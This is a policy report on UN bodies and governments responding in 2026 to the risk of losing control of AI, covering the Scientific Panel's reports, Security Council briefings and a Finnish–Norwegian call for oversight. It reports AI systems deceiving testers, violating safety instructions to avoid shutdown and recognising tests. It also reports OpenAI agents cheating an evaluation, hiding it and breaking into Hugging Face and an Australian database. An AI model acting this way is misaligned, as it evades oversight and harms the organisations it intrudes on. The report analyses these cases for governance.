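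A speaker from the Global Network Initiative said at the afternoon plenary that the communities most affected by AI should help set priorities, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. This is a good way to find harms that officials overlook, but it works less well for a danger that has not yet affected anyone.

Another approach to extreme risks came up at a side event. FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that participants discussed the landmine treaty and the leverage of countries that buy AI or supply the energy and components it needs. That leverage partly answers the objection that smaller states cannot regulate American and Chinese developers. If enough smaller states refused to buy models without independent safety tests, companies would have a commercial reason to accept testing, though less of a reason for models they used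 only internally.

Aneja and Gupta (2026) wrote in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that participants had acknowledged a gap between AI's capabilities and efforts to manage its risks. But the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement from the Co-Chairs' summary, and loss of control is not among them.

Advocates can try again before the second Dialogue, planned for 3–4 May 2027. The president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as the Dialogue's Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Co-Chairs will choose the main topics, so anyone who wants a session on frontier AI needs to persuade them before they publish a programme.

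## What have the UN's own scientific bodies said about losing control of AI?

Two groups of scientists who advise the UN, the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board and the Scientific Panel, have warned that people could lose control of AI. The Board did so in a brief on AI deception, and the Panel in its preliminary report of July 2026 and again that September, after a real incident. The Panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, but has declined to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

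### The Scientific Advisory Board on deception

António Guterres set up his Scientific Advisory Board in 2023 to keep him informed about new science. Its first members included Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li, who both later briefed the Security Council. The Board's short policy brief *AI Deception* warns about losing control of AI. The Board defined deception as behaviour that misleads people or other systems about what an AI system knows, intends or can do. This includes a model hiding its hacking skills from a tester, but not a chatbot inventing a court case by mistake.

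The Board said a system might deceive people because its training accidentally rewards deception or because deception helps it avoid correction or shutdown. The Board concluded that deception can lead to loss of control and "could pose significant global risks".

Apollo Research had made much the same argument to the Advisory Body in March 2024. The reading list with the Board's brief includes two papers led by Apollo researchers and one by Bengio and colleagues on the catastrophic risks of superintelligent agents. Their inclusion doesn't prove they shaped the brief, but it is more direct evidence of outside influence than the similarities between the Future of Life Institute's principles and the Global Digital Compact.

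The Board thought no existing method of detecting deception was sufficient on its own. It called for shared evaluation standards and for action before more deceptive systems are widely used. The Scientific Panel, by contrast, is not allowed to recommend solutions.

### Who is on the Scientific Panel?

The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and the more than 2,600 candidates came from 140, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and Russia, Iran and Israel have one each. Most members are computer scientists, but the Panel also includes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online. Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

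At the launch of the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Ressa told reporters that the members had started in February and written it in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. A journalist asked why they had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make its evidence less credible. Another journalist said climate scientists had spent decades describing global warming without enough effect, and asked whether the Panel should at least be able to say that a certain course could mean the end of humanity.

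Bengio answered that facts and preferences should stay separate because mixing them distorts the truth. That is a good reason for the Panel not to choose between policies, but it doesn't explain why the preliminary report never mentions human extinction. Whether AI could cause extinction is a factual question, even if the answer is uncertain.

Ressa had already given a more likely explanation. She said that 40 scientists who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

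### What did the Panel write about control in July?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) made its main statement on control in the executive summary of the preliminary report. It contains four claims:

- Reliable ways to keep highly autonomous AI under control are "lacking".
- There are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will obey their instructions, and researchers are recording more and more cases of disobedience.
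- In laboratories, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Leading systems are getting better at recognising tests, and could produce misleading results that favour their continued operation.

The first claim is stronger in the summary than in the body of the report, where the Panel calls the same methods "underdeveloped". The second is true but is little evidence of how dangerous AI is. Engineers cannot guarantee that an aircraft will never crash, but they can show from long records that crashes are very rare. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents, and the most capable ones are too new to have one.

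The Panel's source for the claim about shutdown is a 2024 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues, which is also on the Advisory Board's reading list. This evidence, like the test results in the former presidents' report on AGI, shows little about how systems behave in ordinary use.

The Panel also writes that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as companies give them more autonomy. It gives no reference for this and no starting level, so a government cannot tell whether the risk has grown from negligible to small or from small to large. The Panel reasons that agents do longer tasks with less supervision, and that existing oversight would often miss a model that was hiding its abilities or intentions. AI developers also reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress further. If this produced systems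 more capable than people, they would be harder to control.

The Panel describes possible remedies and their limits. A program trained on a model's internal activity may be able to predict whether the model is being honest, but outside evaluators can only use this method on a private model if the company gives them access. Putting a person at every step of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help. The Panel suggests assigning people to the decisions that are most uncertain or hardest to verify automatically.

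Some of this comes close to the advice the Panel is not supposed to give. It says that AI agents "demand" action and rules on liability and incident reporting "need to" establish who was in control of an agent.

### How much of the report is about control?

Loss of control takes up a small part of the report. Four of the Panel's eight general findings are about the concentration of AI development, unequal capacity, neglected languages and the conditions that poorer countries need to benefit from AI. Control comes up mainly in two of the others, on testing and on AI agents. None of the boxed case studies is about it. They cover topics such as school tutoring, food security, deepfakes in elections and mistranslation.

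This emphasis matches what governments had asked about. Bengio said at the launch that member states had many questions about concentration of power and the gap between countries when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June. The emphasis also reflects the evidence, because researchers can measure today's language gaps much more easily than the chance of a future loss of control.

Still, the subject had become much more prominent than in 2023, when the Advisory Body left it out of its list of 30 AI risks. Much of the change came through research that Bengio helped organise. The Panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. The Safety Report is a reasonable source for a panel whose job is to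 summarise existing research, but governments should not count it and the Panel's report as independent confirmation of each other.

The Panel was less careful about uncertainty on control than on other subjects. It lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the use of AI to make biological weapons. The list is only of examples, but it is strange that it omits loss of control, since the Panel gives no estimate of how likely that is or when it might happen, and says that keeping agents controllable is an unsolved problem.

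The Panel is also supposed to document scientific disagreement, but in July it did not mention that experts disagree about this risk. Britain's House of Lords Library had written that experts disagree about "when, if ever" active loss of control will become a significant risk. Yann LeCun had told the Security Council in 2024 that superintelligent systems would remain under human control.

### What did the co-chairs add?

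In July, most news organisations repeated a warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The warning comes from Bengio's statement in the United Nations press release and does not appear in the Panel's report. The report's "no guarantees" sentence is about agents violating instructions. That is a much weaker claim, because an agent can violate an instruction, such as a word limit, without harming anyone.

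| Subject | The report | The co-chairs at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying instructions | No scientific guarantee that agents will not violate them | Ressa: no expert can promise that the most advanced systems will do as they are told |
| Catastrophe | The gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Bengio: science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm |
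| AI that improves AI | Some forecasters expect faster progress | Bengio: some people at AI companies think AI could match the best researchers in 18 months to two years; he doesn't know |
| Humanity as a whole | Extinction not mentioned | Ressa: the risks to "our species" are too high |

Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, attributed the warning about catastrophic harm to the Panel, and eWeek called it the Panel's finding. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quoted the report's sentence about instructions.

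Bengio was more open about uncertainty when speaking to reporters than the Panel was in writing. He said AI's progress might stop the following month or continue exponentially, and that governments needed policies that would work in either case. He thought the trend made continued exponential progress plausible enough to prepare for.

Ressa also claimed more agreement than the text supports when she called the report "the minimum we all agree on". The members claimed only a "broad consensus" and wrote that none of them was expected to endorse every point. The report contains no minority opinions, so a reader cannot tell whether any member objected to the passages on control. The members also wrote that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations, which headlines about a "UN warning" tended to obscure.

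### The September brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had said that it might next write about the environment, child safety or the effectiveness of AI rules. It changed its plans after an attack between May and July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Kahn (2026) describes the attack in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. On 21 September, the day before the general debate opened, the Panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

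Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage in which the Panel distinguished two ways AI can go wrong. A system may make a mistake because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and such mistakes become rarer as systems become more competent. But a misaligned system gets better at pursuing its unwanted goal as its competence grows. The Panel put the OpenAI agents in the second group because they had cheated on an evaluation without being asked to and had tried to hide it.

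Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. Better computer security changes the environment but not the goal, so a more capable agent might later find another way out.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives the brief's definition of loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The incident with OpenAI's agents arguably met part of this definition, because the company had clearly failed to constrain them for a time. But people did stop the agents, and the Panel called the incident a warning about one possible route to loss of control.

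The Panel said that it "does not predict severe loss of control", and that this uncertainty is no evidence that AI will stay controllable. It gave no probability or date. It went further on severity than it had in July. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes a passage saying that some experts find "human marginalisation or extinction" plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely. The Panel added that "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". A UN scientific body had therefore mentioned extinction in a document, along with the disagreement among experts that was missing from the July report.

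The Panel was probably right not to give a number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates do not come from any validated method, so governments should not treat them like other forecasts. A figure from a UN panel would have carried authority that the evidence could not support. But without one, a finance minister choosing between AI safety and flood defences gets little help from the Panel in comparing them.

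The publicity was less restrained than these conclusions. According to the press release, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The Panel had reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) presented the brief as a demand for action. That reading was understandable, because Qinghua Lu, a Panel member from Australia, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

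The Panel noted that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which supports safety organisations' old request for a shared accident database. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". That phrase usually describes the work of the Security Council, though the Panel is only allowed to study non-military AI.

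Guterres issued a statement supporting the brief and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reported that governments were expected to consider the findings at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

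### Did the Panel blame the machines for the companies' failures?

The main criticism of both documents was that the Panel paid too much attention to AI systems and too little to the people who build them. Salvaggio (2026) made this criticism of the July report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He did find one sentence in it sensible, which says that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm. That sentence is in the section on disinformation and human rights, and the Panel did not apply this idea as clearly to AI agents.

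Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, who work at the AI Policy Lab in Sweden, developed the argument after the September brief. They said the OpenAI agents had not malfunctioned, because a harmful shortcut is the logical result when developers give an agent a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce few rules. They considered this a familiar failure of security and oversight, and thought the Panel had made it look like a technical mystery about a new kind of machine.

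Tucker and colleagues also objected to the Panel's language. The Panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, did not imply humanlike minds, and described the results of "deliberate corporate choices". They argued that the Panel did not keep to this, for example when it compared the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in humans. In their view, such text shows only what is plausible given a model's training and the situation, so nobody should read intentions into it.

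The critics are right that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did, and right to be careful about reading a model's text as a confession. But their account of the cause is closer to the Panel's than they suggest. Misalignment means that a system pursues something its developers did not intend, and that includes a system that takes harmful shortcuts because of how they trained and tested it. The danger also does not depend on whether the agent has a mind, since an agent that breaks into a hospital's network causes the hospital the same problem either way.

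The disagreement matters more for the remedy. Tucker and colleagues wanted governments to hold companies liable for misconduct, which would not require anyone to accept a disputed theory about catastrophe. The Panel agreed that civil liability is an established way to make those responsible pay, but noted the difficulty of proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company. The last is the strongest objection to relying on liability alone. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to secure its test environment, but the company could not pay the damages after a large enough disaster.

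A week after the launch, the same Swedish group had argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the report left unclear how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Bengio had said at the launch that refusing to make recommendations protects the science from politics, but this deals only with pressure from governments. The Panel also lists its donors and says that its members serve in a personal capacity, but neither measure shows how members with ties to AI companies, or with well-known views on catastrophic risk, influenced the wording on control. Outsiders could check this if the Panel published the reviewers' comments and its replies, as the UN's climate panel does.

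## What changed in September 2026?

Between 21 and 23 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries asked UN members to explore a new institution for frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that people might lose control of the technology. The United States rejected any global system of control, and the Council does not appear to have adopted anything. The people giving the warning were much more powerful than most of those who gave it in 2023, but they still mainly proposed testing, reporting and further talks.

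Some of the most prominent warnings that month came from people in the industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 per cent. Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower development. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and the UN's Scientific Panel wrote the same month that nobody had a reliable estimate. But governments that wanted to warn about the danger could now quote the people building the models.

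### What did Finland and Norway propose?

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their appeal on 21 September, the day before the general debate. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that he was responding to concerns from AI companies' own representatives (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Norwegian AI researchers disagreed with one another about the risks and the pace of development.

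The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". They made three requests:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
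- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should build on existing international bodies and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

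The first request asks companies for "mandatory" tests, but only governments can make a test mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass such laws. Tests before deployment would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still training and testing the agents responsible. Participants in the Future of Life Institute's consultation had pointed out in 2023 that rules on release do not cover laboratory accidents.

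The third request, for an institution that enables verification, is the most ambitious. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2023 the Simon Institute had used only the IAEA's forum for exchanging experience as a model, whereas an institution that enables verification would be closer to the agency's inspectorate. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio had asked the Security Council to prepare for such verification.

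However, the signatories asked states only to "explore" the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. Crossing one would lead to a meeting, with no agreed response. If a company found that its new model could copy itself to outside computers and hide there, states would have to negotiate a response while the company decided whether to release the model. For this reason, Saad's group of philosophers had recommended in 2024 that governments agree on their response in advance.

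The call does not mention extinction or ask companies to slow down, so it is more cautious than Amodei, Altman and Musk had been earlier that month. The drafters probably kept it moderate to attract signatures, since a government can support testing and incident reports without taking a position on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Who signed, and who did not?

The call had 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as the Commission's president.

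| Region | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain | 11 |
| Middle East, including Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 2 |
| Other parts of Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore | 2 |
| North America | Canada | 1 |
| Oceania | Australia | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | 0 |

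The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, which overlooks Kazakhstan and the two Gulf states.

The signatories made up about a tenth of the UN's members, and more than half were European. They would need many more votes to pass a General Assembly resolution against opposition. Only two of the 87 member states from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean signed. The call tries to address poorer countries' main concern by stating that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. But it offers these countries no money or computing power, and it promises access to "scientific capacity" without explaining who would provide it.

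The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing. All six had signed the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 summit, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not propose an institution with powers of verification. The comparison suggests that governments can agree on a danger much more easily than on who should oversee it, although governments and their views had changed since 2023, especially in Washington.

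Elbalad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the call did not explain these absences. Donald Trump's speech the next day made the American reason clear. Britain had its G20 presidency to promote, France its Security Council meeting and Japan its proposed AI summit. Britain's absence is weak evidence of opposition, because Andy Burnham and Ed Miliband asked for much the same tests and common standards that week.

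China's absence is harder to explain by the content of the call. A foreign ministry spokesperson said on 15 September that China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. A UN institution should have fitted that position, but China was also promoting its own global initiative and may not have wanted to join a mostly European one. It may also have objected to verification, which could require letting foreigners examine Chinese models or data centres.

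None of the signatories is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or the leading Chinese developers, but they have some influence over these companies. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, which places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, is based in the Netherlands. The signatories did not say whether they would use the AI Act or ASML's position to support their demands.

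AlgorithmWatch thought governments should have started with the laws they already had. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that governments were losing control of the companies, not the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. The EU and the United States could already enforce European rules and laws against hacking, and he thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour.

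This is a strong criticism of the call's timetable. Governments would not need a new institution or agreement about misalignment to fine a company for breaking into another company's computers. But prosecution usually comes after the damage, and the threat of prison works best on executives who know how to make their systems safe. If the Scientific Panel was right that reliable methods of control are lacking, governments may also need the power to stop a company from building a system it cannot control. They can enforce existing laws while they negotiate new ones.

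### Guterres and Trump in the General Assembly

António Guterres had welcomed the call the day it was launched, including the idea of an institution that could set standards and convene states. On 22 September he called for the responsible pacing of AI. He did not say how fast development should go, but he went further than the Finnish and Norwegian text, which warns about the pace without requesting a change. Guterres had welcomed proposals for an agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023. His term is due to end in December 2026, and his successor will have to decide how hard to press for one.

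Trump took the opposite position the same day. He told the Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He said that the United States led China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and that he did not want to stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

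MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reported that Trump also criticised warnings that AI could "kill us all" or that robots could attack people. But he said that government would monitor the technology and could use existing law enforcement powers.

Trump argued mainly that AI is a race and whoever wins it "wins". This argument, like Oliver Dowden's remarks about a race in 2023, is a good reason not to slow down alone, but a much weaker reason to reject limits that China would also have to observe. Trump also assumed that the winner could control what it had built, which was the point in dispute.

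Trump also wanted the United States to stop saying "artificial intelligence" and to use "superintelligence" in government documents instead, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He hoped other countries would do the same. People worried about catastrophe generally use "superintelligence" as Dowden had in 2023, to mean AI that surpasses human intelligence. If diplomats adopted Trump's vocabulary, a proposal to limit superintelligence would appear to cover every chatbot, and its supporters would need a new word for the systems that worried them.

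### What did the company heads and Bengio tell the Security Council?

France held the Council's presidency in September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting on the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

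France's argument had a precedent. In 2004 the Council adopted resolution 1540, which obliges all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The Council could in theory adopt a similar resolution on AI models that help people make such weapons. The argument applies less directly to AI that escapes its developer, since that might be an industrial accident rather than an attack.

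That day, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. OpenAI had informed the Australian government months after the incident, in a message to a general email address, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). A government that finds an intruder in its network may first suspect a hostile state, so a slow report of such an accident could be dangerous even when the intruder does little damage.

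Global Times had reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to brief the Council. The briefers quoted in later news coverage were Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.

Amodei described two dangers, misuse and loss of control, and said that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Jack Clark, his co-founder, had not mentioned extinction or permanent loss of control when he briefed the Security Council in 2023. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, evaluation systems that keep up with AI, and common global standards for testing models.

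His example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Almost any government could accept this, partly because it would change little. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans its members from developing such weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 covers private groups. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it gave AI companies duties, such as checking whether a model can help design a pathogen and withholding any model that can.

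Amodei also said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure everything it releases is safe. This promise does not cover unreleased models, including those still being tested. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic, like Meta, had revealed that its models hacked other organisations during testing.

Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of power grids and other infrastructure to share warnings. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

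Altman's condition about evidence is stronger than Amodei's promise because it applies before a company builds a system, not just before it releases one. If companies followed it strictly, they might have to stop training more capable models for now, since the Scientific Panel had found no reliable way to keep highly autonomous AI under control. But in the published accounts, Altman did not suggest that anyone outside the company should judge whether the evidence was strong enough.

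**Delangue** spoke as the head of a company that AI agents had attacked. "We were attacked by AI but, more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. He asked for better standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI. He was concerned about attackers having better AI than defenders, and about a few companies and countries having better AI than everyone else. He recommended open-source models as a remedy and objected to "fear-based narratives" about AI, including images from science fiction.

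Hugging Face's experience is a good reason to give defenders access to capable models. It doesn't show that defenders will always win, and attackers can use open models too. Delangue also had a commercial interest in his recommendation, because developers use Hugging Face's platform to share open models.

Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", a year after asking it to plan for loss of control even if the probability was small. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and called for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, he also wanted governments to license frontier AI and pointed out that the companies themselves admitted catastrophic risks.

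His request for licensing is in tension with his role as co-chair of the Scientific Panel. In July he had declined to recommend an international body to examine new models because he did not want to politicise the Panel's work. He was free to give the Council his own opinion, but news reports introduced him as the Panel's co-chair. A government that disliked licensing could now argue that the Panel's science served its co-chair's political aims.

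| Briefer | Main danger | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Misuse and loss of control | Ban on using AI for biological weapons; common tests; verification |
| Altman | AI that outpaces institutions, concentrates power or makes decisions people cannot control | Common standards; rapid incident reports; secure channels for warnings |
| Delangue | Unequal access to powerful AI | Disclosure of incidents; open-source models |
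| Bengio | Misuse, concentration of power and loss of control | Licensing; shared incident reports; AI that is safe by design |

All four wanted better incident reporting. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists it among Amodei's proposals. Safety organisations had been asking the UN for this since 2023, and two of the companies involved in that summer's incidents now supported it. The common definition of an incident that Bengio requested would have to come first, because without one each company could decide for itself whether an agent's unauthorised access to a database was serious enough to report.

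### How did governments reply?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme" and said that international dialogue could not be allowed to "drift towards global governance". According to *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (News, 2026), he told other governments to regulate AI for their own people, as American legislators would for theirs. He said the US government had already worked with frontier companies on testing, set up clearinghouses to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, and clarified which existing laws applied to harmful uses.

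The first of Kratsios's two main arguments was that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand. Detailed rules can go out of date or prohibit the wrong things. But Dowden had used the same lack of understanding in 2023 as a reason to act early, and a rule requiring companies to test a model before releasing it does not require anyone to understand the model in advance. Kratsios's argument would also count against the national laws he recommended.

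His second argument was that voters can remove a government that regulates badly but not a global regulator. This is a serious objection to giving a UN body power over companies, but national regulation gives little protection to people at risk from AI built in other countries. Australians can vote on what OpenAI may sell in Australia, but the agent that accessed their health statistics was not an imported product, and Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested it.

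Kratsios also defended "permissionless innovation", which means that companies may build things without the government's permission. Licensing requires that permission, so he disagreed much more with Bengio than with Altman. A company could follow common standards and report incidents without needing a license.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also criticized major powers for using a technological monopoly in a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. On military AI, he said people must always keep the final decision, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化*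 (2026).

Fu said much the same as Zhang Jun had in 2023, supporting controls while complaining about exclusive groups. This consistency makes it less likely that China was only reacting to that week's news. China still tied safety to access to technology, so a proposal that dealt only with safety might not win its support.

Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI, and Miliband presented Britain's proposals on testing, transparency and resilience.

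Published accounts describe a briefing with speeches but no vote or agreed statement. The United States could have vetoed a resolution, and a formal statement by the Council's president needs the agreement of all 15 members. Kratsios's speech made either outcome very unlikely. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, which had all signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, were then on the Council but could not have overcome an American veto.

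The United States was willing to cooperate with China outside the UN. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The Center on International Cooperation called the result a "narrow" deal on incidents. Xi said at the meeting that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

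Trump accepted an international arrangement on AI with the only country he saw as a serious rival, but rejected institutions in which other countries would share control. A direct channel between the two main AI powers could help prevent a military crisis, but it would not have given Australia any right to be told about the agent in its database.

### Were the companies giving a warning or trying to shape the rules?

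There are good reasons to take the company heads' warning seriously. They know more than almost anyone else about models that the public has not seen. Altman spoke two months after his company's agents had attacked another briefer's company, and rapid incident reporting would make such embarrassments harder to keep private. A company that is really worried also has a reason to ask for common rules, because it may lose customers and investors to competitors if it slows down alone.

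But the company heads also stood to benefit. Warnings that AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity can help persuade investors that it is very valuable. Amodei combined his warning with news of a biological discovery that Anthropic said its AI had helped make and that he thought might be useful in gene therapy. Large developers already test their models and have staff to deal with regulators, so an international standard based on their methods would probably cost them less than it would cost a new competitor.

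Altman and Amodei also risked little by asking for international rules in a body where the United States has a veto, the day after its president had rejected global control. On 24 September Altman was a guest at a White House dinner with Trump and Xi. The companies' requests in Washington, where a law could bind them, are better evidence of what they want than a speech at the UN.

Both explanations can be true, since a person may sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and still prefer rules that suit their company. The industry also did not have a single position. In his speech, Delangue attacked the kind of frightening language that the other two had used. His preferred remedy suited his business at least as well as theirs suited OpenAI and Anthropic.

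Governments can check the warning without deciding whether the companies are sincere. The Scientific Panel had examined the OpenAI incident and treated it as evidence of misalignment, so the claim that companies cannot always control their agents does not depend on Altman's word. The proposed rules should be judged by whether anyone outside the company can block a system. Altman told the Council that companies should have strong evidence of safety before building a system. As he described this principle, the company would decide whether the evidence was good enough, whereas a government would decide under licensing.

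France's next initiative left this power with the companies. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron's office, the Élysée, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes safe and widely available AI as a "common responsibility". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French Center for AI Safety, which had helped to organise the red lines appeal, said that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. Shutdown mechanisms directly address the danger of losing control of AI, but outsiders would need to test them on each company's most capable models to find out whether they work.

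## How much of this reached UN decisions?

Very little of this reached UN decisions. By early December 2026, member states had created a scientific panel, which writes about losing control of AI, and a yearly meeting where governments can discuss it. They had not required any company to test, limit or shut down a frontier model. In November 2026 they divided over a Russian draft on sharing AI technology, but the reported objections were not about catastrophic risk.

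### Six outcomes and four questions

Four questions help to separate a decision that could restrain a developer from one that only mentions AI:

- **Does it name loss of control or advanced general-purpose AI?** "Safe, secure and trustworthy" does not count, because the phrase fits a medical scanner as well as a frontier model.
- **Does it place a duty on developers?** A recommendation that a company can lawfully ignore is not a duty.
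- **Does it create a body with powers?** Such a body could demand information from governments or companies, inspect them or stop them.
- **Does it create a source of knowledge?** Somebody must have the continuing job of assessing AI's risks and reporting to governments.

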